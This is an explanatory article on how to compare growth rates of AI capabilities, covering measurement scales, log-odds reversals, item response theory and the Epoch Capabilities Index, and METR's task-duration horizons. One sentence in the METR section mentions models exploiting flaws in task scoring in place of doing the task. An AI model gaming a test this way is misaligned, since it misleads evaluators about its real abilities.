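# Comparing how fast different AI capabilities grow

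## What it means to say that one AI capability grows faster than another

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. For example, a benchmark might consist of a few hundred programming problems, with the percentage solved as the score. Plotting the scores of successive models against their release dates gives a curve for each skill. The curves usually follow frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. People conclude from these curves that AI is improving quickly at one thing and slowly at another, but comparing two curves is harder than reading one because the benchmarks rarely share a unit.

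One such comparison is whether skill at writing software and breaking into computer systems grows faster than foresight, the ability to predict events in the world or the consequences of one's own actions. A system could be better at one kind of prediction than the other, for example forecasting elections well but misjudging what its next command will do to a server. Tests of coding and hacking report the share of tasks that a model solves, or how long a task it can handle, measured in hours of human work. Tests of forecasting often report a Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. A fall in Brier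 score from 0.20 to 0.15 and a rise from 40% to 60% of programming tasks solved are both improvements, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers alone which is larger.

A score also depends on how the model is tested. Testers run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. *CurveShift* (2026), a paper on measuring the progress of AI agents, cites evidence that the choice of scaffold can change scores as much as the choice of model. The scaffold is part of elicitation, which covers everything testers do to draw performance out of a model, including prompts, number of attempts and computing budget. Scores are also limited by saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A curve may flatten just below 100% only because the benchmark has no harder tasks left.

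### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions we can draw from a set of numbers depend on the kind of scale the numbers are on. The standard classification, set out in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), sorts scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing what they stand for.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but doesn't show how much harder. Squaring every number would lose no information, and neither would any other monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the values in the same order.

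On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times Celsius temperature plus 32, so if one rise is twice another in Celsius, it is twice the other in Fahrenheit too. The zero, however, is a convention. Ratio scales, such as length, weight and elapsed time, have a true zero, so multiples have meaning and one delay can be double another. The only change of units that preserves these multiples is multiplication by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies these scale types to AI. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal, an ability score from a suitable statistical model would be interval, and training time and energy use are ratio quantities.

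A growth rate is a difference divided by a length of time, so it needs at least an interval scale. A percentage rate also divides that difference by the starting value, so it needs a true zero. If a day warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, the temperature rises by 100% in Celsius, by 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68), and by about 3.5% in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Doubling times, the usual way to describe exponential growth, also need a true zero because they measure how long a quantity takes to become twice as large.

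Comparing the growth of two skills requires more than an interval scale for each. If coding and forecasting had interval scales with their own arbitrary units, we could tell whether progress in coding sped up from one year to the next, but not whether coding grew faster than forecasting, because a forecasting unit one-tenth the size would make forecasting appear to grow ten times as fast. The comparison requires either the same unit for both skills or ratio scales for both, since units cancel out of percentage growth rates on a ratio scale. For example, economists can say that output grew faster than population, even though output is measured in money and population in people.

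Some company safety policies already depend on claims about rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the capability levels at which AI developers promise extra precautions, quotes one such threshold from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That threshold depends partly on whether aggregate AI capabilities progress at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions to AI research. "Double the rate" has a definite meaning only if capabilities are measured on a scale where equal steps represent equal progress.

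### A reversal worked in full

Suppose that in one year the best models go from 10% to 40% on a test of skill A, and from 90% to 99% on a test of skill B. Which skill grew faster?

| Measure of the gain | Skill A | Skill B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 9 | A |
| Multiple of the starting success rate | 4 | 1.1 | A |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 2.40 | B |
| Factor by which the error rate fell | 1.5 | 10 | B |

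Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They rise from ln(10/90) = −2.20 to ln(40/60) = −0.41 for skill A, and from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(99/1) = 4.60 for skill B. The error rate falls from 90% to 60% for skill A and from 10% to 1% for skill B.

The arithmetic in every line of the table is correct. Converting percentages to log-odds preserves the ranking of models on each test, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage rises, but it reverses which skill appears to have grown faster. The two gains cover ranges of the scale that don't overlap, so an order-preserving rescaling can be chosen to make either gain larger than the other by any amount.

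Some comparisons depend less on how scores are scaled. If skill B had risen from 20% to 30%, its range would fall entirely within A's range of 10% to 40%, so A would have gained more under any order-preserving rescaling applied to both tests. This still assumes that a score of 30% represents the same level of ability on each test.

The choice of scale can also change the shape of a single curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord also compares reliability with the mean time between failures. The time between failures can grow towards infinity as a certain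 date approaches, while the percentage of correct answers just reaches 100. Skill B shows the start of this pattern, as its failures fall from one in ten tasks to one in a hundred. Sudden jumps may also result from the choice of scale. *CurveShift* recounts that the "emergent abilities" researchers reported as models grew larger were largely an artefact of nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

### The argument that capability has no good axis

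Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (August 2026), an essay supported by the research organisation Forethought, that no existing measure provides a good vertical axis for AI capability. A good axis would be an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better".

Two links connect a test result to what people want to know. The first is between the measurement and the thing measured, such as marks on a mathematics test and skill at answering such questions. The second is between the thing measured and what people care about, which might be being good at mathematics. For a claim about order, both links can be loose, and the higher scorer is still probably the better mathematician. A claim about size needs links that are close to lawlike. Sprinting nearly meets this requirement, because a time over 100 metres is almost what "fast" means. Football does not,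 because running twice as fast does not make anyone twice as good a footballer, even though running speed helps and has exact units and a true zero.

Benchmark scores are like the football example. A score has a true zero when it counts solved tasks, so 20% is double 10%, but it has no reliable floor or ceiling as a measure of ability. A model that solves nothing on a hard test may still have some skill, and a model that solves everything may have room to improve. The value of an improvement also depends on the use. For an autopilot, in Lewis's example, perhaps only the last fractions of a percent matter, whereas for scientific breakthroughs any success rate above zero might be transformative.

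In February, Lizka (2026) made a related complaint in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* about how people build benchmarks. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. For example, FrontierMath has 300 difficult mathematics problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. That gain could come from a real acceleration in mathematical skill or from one new trick that solved 60 similar problems. Lizka would still use such scores to rank models loosely and record milestones, but not to declare a slowdown or extend a trend line. Lizka considers Brier scores somewhat better because they are clearly defined measurements with units built into the activity, though they are a less direct measure of what people care about.

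Lewis extends the objection to the two best-known summary measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI and the task-length measure from the AI evaluator METR. The index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, and Lewis reads the task-length measure as roughly an exponential of a test score.

Temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people want to measure. Neither liquid expands evenly, so scales based on the two disagree. Physicists arrived at a real temperature scale and better thermometers by going back and forth between theory and instruments. Lewis allows that AI measurement might develop the same way. AI models are in principle better subjects than people because they do not tire, and experimenters can reset them or remove parts of them.

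The hope is limited. Thermometers that use different liquids give slightly different scales, but measures of AI differ in the shape of the curve, and AI has few fixed points, like the freezing and boiling of water, for checking an instrument. In the meantime, Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units. For the risk from AI hacking, those could be incidents, insurance premiums and publicly catalogued software flaws.

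Lewis accepts that people can roughly order gaps between levels as well as the levels themselves. They can see, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, a large enough difference between two AI trends might be obvious to everyone without an exact scale. Problems arise when the difference is small or when someone tries to put a number on it.

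### Scales that serve a stated purpose

Lewis's objection applies most strongly to capability as such, and is much weaker once someone specifies what the number is for. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the winning number with her own ticket, using it only as a label. She then looked round the room and doubted that 126 people had come, which treats the number as a count with a true zero. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which requires only that the numbers be ordered. The type of scale depended on the question and on knowing how the organisers had handed out the tickets.

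Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages don't fit neatly into any of Stevens's types because they have a limit at both ends, and that treating a slightly miscalibrated measure as only a ranking throws away much of its information. Stevens had already conceded in 1946 that averaging ordinal data, though strictly improper, often leads to fruitful results.

Whether skill A or skill B improved more depends on what the skill is used for. Suppose an operator wants ten tasks done in a row with nobody checking, and failures are independent. The chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 90% for skill B, but only from practically nothing to about one in 10,000 for skill A, so the operator gains more from the progress in B. An attacker who can retry freely cares instead about the average number of attempts needed for a success. That number falls from 10 to 2.5 for skill A and only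 from 1.11 to 1.01 for skill B, so the attacker gains more from the progress in A. Neither comparison requires deciding how much capability a percentage point represents.

The growth of two capabilities can be compared relative to a stated purpose, but the result may reverse for a different purpose. A claim that hacking is outpacing foresight therefore can't be checked unless it specifies the purpose. Coding and foresight can also be measured on the same scale only if they serve the same purpose.

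### Four questions that people run together

"Is coding ahead of foresight?" can mean at least four things, and they make different demands on the data.

Someone may be asking which skill is at a higher level. This only requires ranking the two levels, but they are measured on different tests, so people must first agree on how to match a level on one test to a level on the other. A common choice is to match levels that have equal standing among human professionals. Raw scores don't work for this, since 90% on an easy test can reflect less skill than 10% on a hard one.

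The worked example compares how fast two skills are rising, which requires a common unit or a ratio scale for each. A skill that is far behind another can still be rising faster.

Asking which skill reaches a given threshold first requires fewer assumptions than comparing growth rates. The date on which models first outscore a typical expert is the same whether scores are given as percentages or log-odds, because changing the scale moves the threshold along with the scores. But the answer depends on where the two thresholds are set, and a slowly improving skill can reach its threshold first because it started close to it.

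Whether the gap between two capabilities is widening depends on both their levels and their growth rates. If we treat the two tests in the example as comparable, B's lead over A shrinks from 80 percentage points to 59 but grows from 4.39 to 5.00 in log-odds. The change in the gap can also be ambiguous on a ratio scale. If models go from handling 10-hour tasks to 15-hour tasks in one field, and from 1-hour to 2-hour tasks in another, the first field's lead grows from 9 hours to 13 as a difference but shrinks from 10 times to 7.5 times as a ratio.

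Researchers have four main ways of comparing results from different tests. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts it to place AI models and whole benchmarks on one numerical scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the model's success at a stated rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes time horizons at 50% and 80% success. Human baselines record how a defined group of people performs on the same tasks, so that progress can be measured by which people a model outperforms. Adjusted scores account for elicitation, so that gains from a larger computing budget or a better scaffold are not mistaken for improvements in the model itself.

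## Item response theory: placing models and tests on one scale

IRT comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together so that they can compare students who sat different exams. Comparing AI models poses the same problem, because benchmarks saturate so quickly that old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the equation that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks.

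### The equation

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, while ability has no obvious ceiling. Log-odds remove the ceiling, since they grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. The equation assumes that the log-odds of a model's score rise in a straight line with its capability:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which IRT calls its discrimination. Solving for the score gives the form that Epoch AI publishes:

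score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. Statisticians call it the link function because it connects the observed score to the unobserved capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. *A Rosetta Stone* justifies the curve by its simplicity. Scores should rise roughly in proportion to capability in the middle of a benchmark's range, and flatten where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy.

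The slope determines how much a model's capability must increase to raise its score by a given amount. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% requires a rise of 2.77 in log-odds, which, divided by the slope, is about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is easier also depends on the model's capability. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

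Slopes differ partly because of how people choose questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive to differences between models far from it. Mixing easy and hard questions gives some sensitivity over a wide range, but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

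Textbook IRT works with individual questions, but Epoch AI uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published results for single questions. *A Rosetta Stone* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight in the results, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### Two benchmarks and three models

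Suppose model X has taken only benchmark P, model Z has taken only benchmark Q, and model Y has taken both.

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 27% | not taken |
| Model Y | 73% | 27% |
| Model Z | not taken | 73% |

We can set P's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A score of 27% has log-odds of about −1 and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, so X has a capability of −1 and Y a capability of 1. If Q's slope is also 1, Y's 27% on Q puts Q's difficulty one unit above Y's capability, at 2. Z's 73% on Q then puts Z's capability at 3. X and Z never took the same test, but we can tell that they are four units apart because Y took both tests.

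This calculation assumed Q's slope, which the four scores don't determine. If the slope were 2, the same log-odds would correspond to half as large a gap between a model's capability and Q's difficulty, so Q's difficulty would be 1.5 and Z's capability would be 2. Both slopes reproduce all four scores exactly. But if the three models came out a year apart, capability rose by two units each year under the original slope, and by two units and then one under a slope of 2.

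Testing a fourth model on both benchmarks would show whether Q's slope is 1 or 2. If the model scored 50% on P, a slope of 1 would predict a score of 12% on Q, and a slope of 2 would predict 5%. An index of this kind therefore needs many models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

Real links are often weaker than Y's. Epoch AI illustrates the index with three mathematics benchmarks. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. GPT-5 has scores only on the two harder benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. One of the models connecting them is GPT-4o mini, which scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Both scores are near the ends of the curve, where it is nearly flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. The full index has many more benchmarks and links, but it also has many models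 that score near the top of an old benchmark and near the bottom of a new one.

The choice of 0 and 1 for benchmark P was arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we halve them all and double every slope. *A Rosetta Stone* sets its scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead stretches and shifts the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one of its units equals roughly 24 index points. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the paper's scale and 15% higher on the index. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because the index is at best an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero.

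### How fast the general index has risen

*A Rosetta Stone* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of all possible pairings. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. It then fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring predicted scores as close as possible to actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation.

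Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The frontier follows a fairly straight line over time, even though the equation contains no release dates or computing budgets that would force capability to rise steadily. The median estimate was almost the same, at 0.54 units a year, across 100 runs in which the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

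To test for acceleration, the researchers fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier. The best fit placed the join in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just short of the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold.

They also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two or three months of the change. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulated histories that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. With so many false alarms, the break in April 2024 is weak evidence of a real acceleration unless other evidence supports it.

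Using results up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier of non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The faster trend is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, and the slower one on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

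The claim that reasoning models moved ahead doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale, because any monotone transformation of the index preserves the order of scores. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024 and scores 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best of the models without long reasoning, came out two months later and scores 137.6. The two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Spacing does matter for the claim that the frontier of reasoning models rises more than twice as fast, which assumes that ten points near 130 represent as much progress as ten points near 155.

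### An index for each domain

A general index can't show whether coding is improving faster than another skill, because it combines them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in the chosen domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. For cybersecurity, which the general index barely covers, Epoch AI first adds 34 cyber benchmarks and fits everything again.

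Epoch AI warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress between domains. Each index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Every domain therefore shows a 20-point gain between those two models, regardless of the actual progress in that domain.

The problem would remain without these fixed points. Suppose coding skill, measured in a true common unit, always equalled twice the general capability C, and so rose twice as fast. Take a coding benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 280 in that unit. The log-odds of a model's score would be 0.1(2C − 280), or 0.2(C − 140). A general index fitted to these scores would give the benchmark a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 140. The coding index would then equal C instead of 2C, because the fit would have treated coding's faster growth as a steeper slope.

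A domain index can still show when a model departs from the domain's trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Changing the unit of the cyber index wouldn't change this estimate, because the model's lead in index points and the trend's yearly rise would scale by the same factor. But the estimate doesn't show whether the cyber trend is steeper than the trend in mathematics.

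Another approach is to look at residuals, the differences between a model's actual scores and those the general index predicts. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude's coding advantage persisted across most generations, while its shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have mathematics indices within one point of their general index.

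Residuals reveal specialisation well because they compare models on the same benchmark, but they are much less useful for comparing how fast capabilities grow in different domains. If every developer's models improve unusually fast at coding, the fitted slopes and difficulties of the coding benchmarks absorb most of the improvement, as in the calculation above, leaving little in the residuals.

### Several dimensions and their units

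Using one number for each model is reasonable only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

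These correlations contain almost no information about relative speed. If every new model is better than the last at both coding and forecasting, the two rankings agree perfectly even if one skill improves ten times as fast. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart fall in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations.

There is also evidence of a second dimension. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which *A Rosetta Stone* cites, used principal components analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Two combinations explained most of the variation. One was general capability, close to what the ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Two models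 with the same ECI can therefore have quite different skills.

Multidimensional IRT builds this into the equation by giving each model several abilities. With two abilities, the log-odds of a score become:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and the loadings a₁ and a₂ measure how much each ability counts on the benchmark. The parameter d sets the level that the weighted abilities must reach for a score of 50%. A pure coding benchmark would have a loading of zero on forecasting.

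Coding and forecasting each have their own axis in the same equation, but the unit of each axis is arbitrary, so which skill appears to grow faster depends on the units chosen. Suppose that in one year the best models' coding ability rises from 1 to 3 and their forecasting ability from 1 to 2, so that coding seems to grow twice as fast. If we multiply every forecasting ability by 10 and divide every forecasting loading by 10, the product a₂θ₂ stays the same for every model and benchmark, and so does every predicted score. But forecasting ability now rises from 10 to 20, five times as much as coding.

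More benchmark results can't settle which version is right because both predict the same results. Statisticians often choose units by setting the spread of abilities among the test-takers to 1 on each axis. This measures growth relative to how much the tested models differ, so adding weak old models would change the unit. To compare slopes on two axes, we need a unit from outside the equation, such as the distance between the same two groups of people on both axes, or a purpose that both skills serve.

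Researchers built a version of the ECI with four axes in August 2026. It is Bayesian, meaning that it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best estimate, and it includes several groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most on each:

- Fluid Intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
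- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, from science questions and FrontierMath
- Agentic Capabilities, from long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro
- Legacy QA, from older question-answering tests that are now mostly saturated

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores better than a one-axis version did. However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores.

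With so few scores, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The researchers obtained consistent axes only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. Legacy QA has a further weakness because no current frontier model has been tested on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

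The units on these four axes cannot be compared with each other, just as in the coding and forecasting example. The results that can be compared across axes are about thresholds, such as which human groups the best models have passed on each. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge but still below the experts on fluid intelligence.

None of the four axes measures foresight, and none of the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone* tests forecasts of real events. Only one, Cybench, is about hacking. Adding forecasting tests would require another choice of scale, because Epoch AI includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, and the equation treats higher scores as better. Brier scores, for which lower is better, would have to be converted, and the choice of conversion would affect how fast forecasting appears to improve.

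### Where the intervals come from

The ECI is more than a ranking only if the intervals on its scale are meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point jump is equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, comparing the index to IQ. IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. In the ECI, the link function determines the spacing, as the bell curve does for IQ.

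Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 88% to 98%, because each adds about 2 to the log-odds. Under a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, the first rise would be almost four times as large as the second. The two fit the data almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone* reports that the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%, and that both predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well.

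This choice has a limited effect in practice. Most models have scores on several benchmarks, and their mid-range scores, where the two curves are similar, help determine their positions. Lewis accepts that another reasonable link function would mainly change small gaps, such as the one between two consecutive versions of Gemini, and would leave the overall pattern intact. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so a plot of ranks looks much the same.

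A more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Nothing guarantees that, on every benchmark, going from 22% to 37% takes as much additional capability as going from 88% to 95%. Mokken scaling drops this assumption and allows each benchmark its own rising curve. But its capability estimates only rank the models, because any transformation that preserves their order fits equally well.

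Psychologists can also go in the opposite direction and use only questions with the same slope, as in the Rasch model. A given gap between two test-takers then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, which gives the unit a clear meaning. But it is still a unit of success at benchmark questions, so Lewis's objection that test results are only loosely linked to what people care about still applies. The ECI falls between the two methods. It lets slopes vary, so it lacks the Rasch model's simple unit, but it keeps a common curve, which is the source of the intervals, as the comparison with Mokken scaling shows.

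Lewis also describes a puzzle from Joel Michell, a critic of measurement in psychology. If every benchmark had a sharp threshold, so that all models below it scored 0% and all models above it scored 100%, the results would give only the order of models and benchmarks, with no intervals between them. The intervals exist because models sometimes fail at tasks near their level. Lewis is not sure that this is a fatal objection, because a sharp threshold provides less information than a gradual curve.

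People's impressions offer a rough check on the intervals, and they disagree with the index in at least one case. With older data included, *A Rosetta Stone* places GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The paper suggests that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse early data made the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never had to match how impressive people found the jumps.

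### Sharper benchmarks and the 2024 acceleration

Benchmark builders look for tasks that separate the models they expect to test, so benchmarks change as the models do. In the example with benchmarks P and Q, progress from Y to Z was either two units or one, depending on how sharply the newer benchmark separated models.

Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Without the penalty that holds the fitted values down, the ratio is about 2. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. Lewis suggests that the new tests gave those skills more weight in the index, and that this at least partly explains the apparent acceleration that year.

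Steeper slopes fit this explanation because, as the coding calculation above shows, benchmarks appear steeper when the skill they test grows faster than general capability. If reasoning skills began improving faster in 2024 while other skills continued as before, an index filled with new reasoning tests would show some of the difference as steeper slopes and some as faster general progress, even though only reasoning had accelerated.

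Lewis acknowledges that steeper slopes don't prove this. The new benchmarks may be sharper, in which case the equation accounts for it and the capability estimates are correct. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp because most of the tested models are recent and score near the top, which leaves little data on the steep part of the curve.

According to Lewis, Epoch AI checked whether the break in the index also appeared in WeirdML alone, in a set of mathematics benchmarks, and in time horizons, which come from a closely related equation that uses human working time as the measure of difficulty. Progress sped up around 2024 on the mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not on WeirdML.

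The two measures that agree with the index may share its weakness. Only one of the mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than those of the later ones. Lewis argues that the longer tasks behind the time horizons also separate models more sharply than the shorter ones. WeirdML avoids the problem because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so the mix of tests can't shift towards newer kinds. Its steady trend supports Lewis's explanation, although an acceleration elsewhere might not show up in one benchmark of machine-learning problems.

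The random selections in *A Rosetta Stone* don't resolve this either, because each one drew on the same mixture of older and newer benchmarks. Lewis did not refit the index to only the older or only the newer benchmarks, expecting the smaller samples to be too noisy to reveal a real break. A better test would run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of benchmarks with a wide enough range of difficulty to distinguish all the models.

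## Task-duration horizons: measuring difficulty in human working time

The units of item response theory are arbitrary because a task's difficulty is estimated from the test-takers' own results. METR avoids this by timing people on each task and measuring its difficulty by the time they need. A model's ability can then be expressed as a length of human working time, called its time horizon. Working time has a true zero, so a horizon can double, and an hour is the same length in every field. But time horizons provide a common unit for comparing two skills only if extra length makes tasks harder for AI to a similar degree in both fields, and often it doesn't.

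### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take one minute to about 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks take eight hours each. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes people 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.

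METR first timed contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. This leaves out failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute.

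METR then runs the AI model in a scaffold, currently six times per task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Software scores each run as a success or failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The third step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

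With t in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The equation is a form of item response theory in which each task's difficulty is fixed in advance as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it.

The horizons follow from α and β. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, which the curve reaches when log₂(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). An 80% success rate has log-odds of ln(4) ≈ 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

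Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of 2-hour tasks. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 over three doublings of task length, so β, the drop per doubling, is 1.39/3, or about 0.46. Since 2 hours is 120 minutes, α, the log-odds for one-minute tasks, is 0.46 × log₂(120), or about 3.2, which corresponds to 96% success. The same curve predicts 61% success on one-hour tasks, 28% on 8-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

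Slopes from different documents are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the fall in log-odds when a task becomes 2.72 times as long, rather than twice as long. The slope in the example becomes 0.67, and the 80% horizon is still 120 × (1/4)^1.5 = 15 minutes. METR calculates confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks within each family, and attempts at each task.

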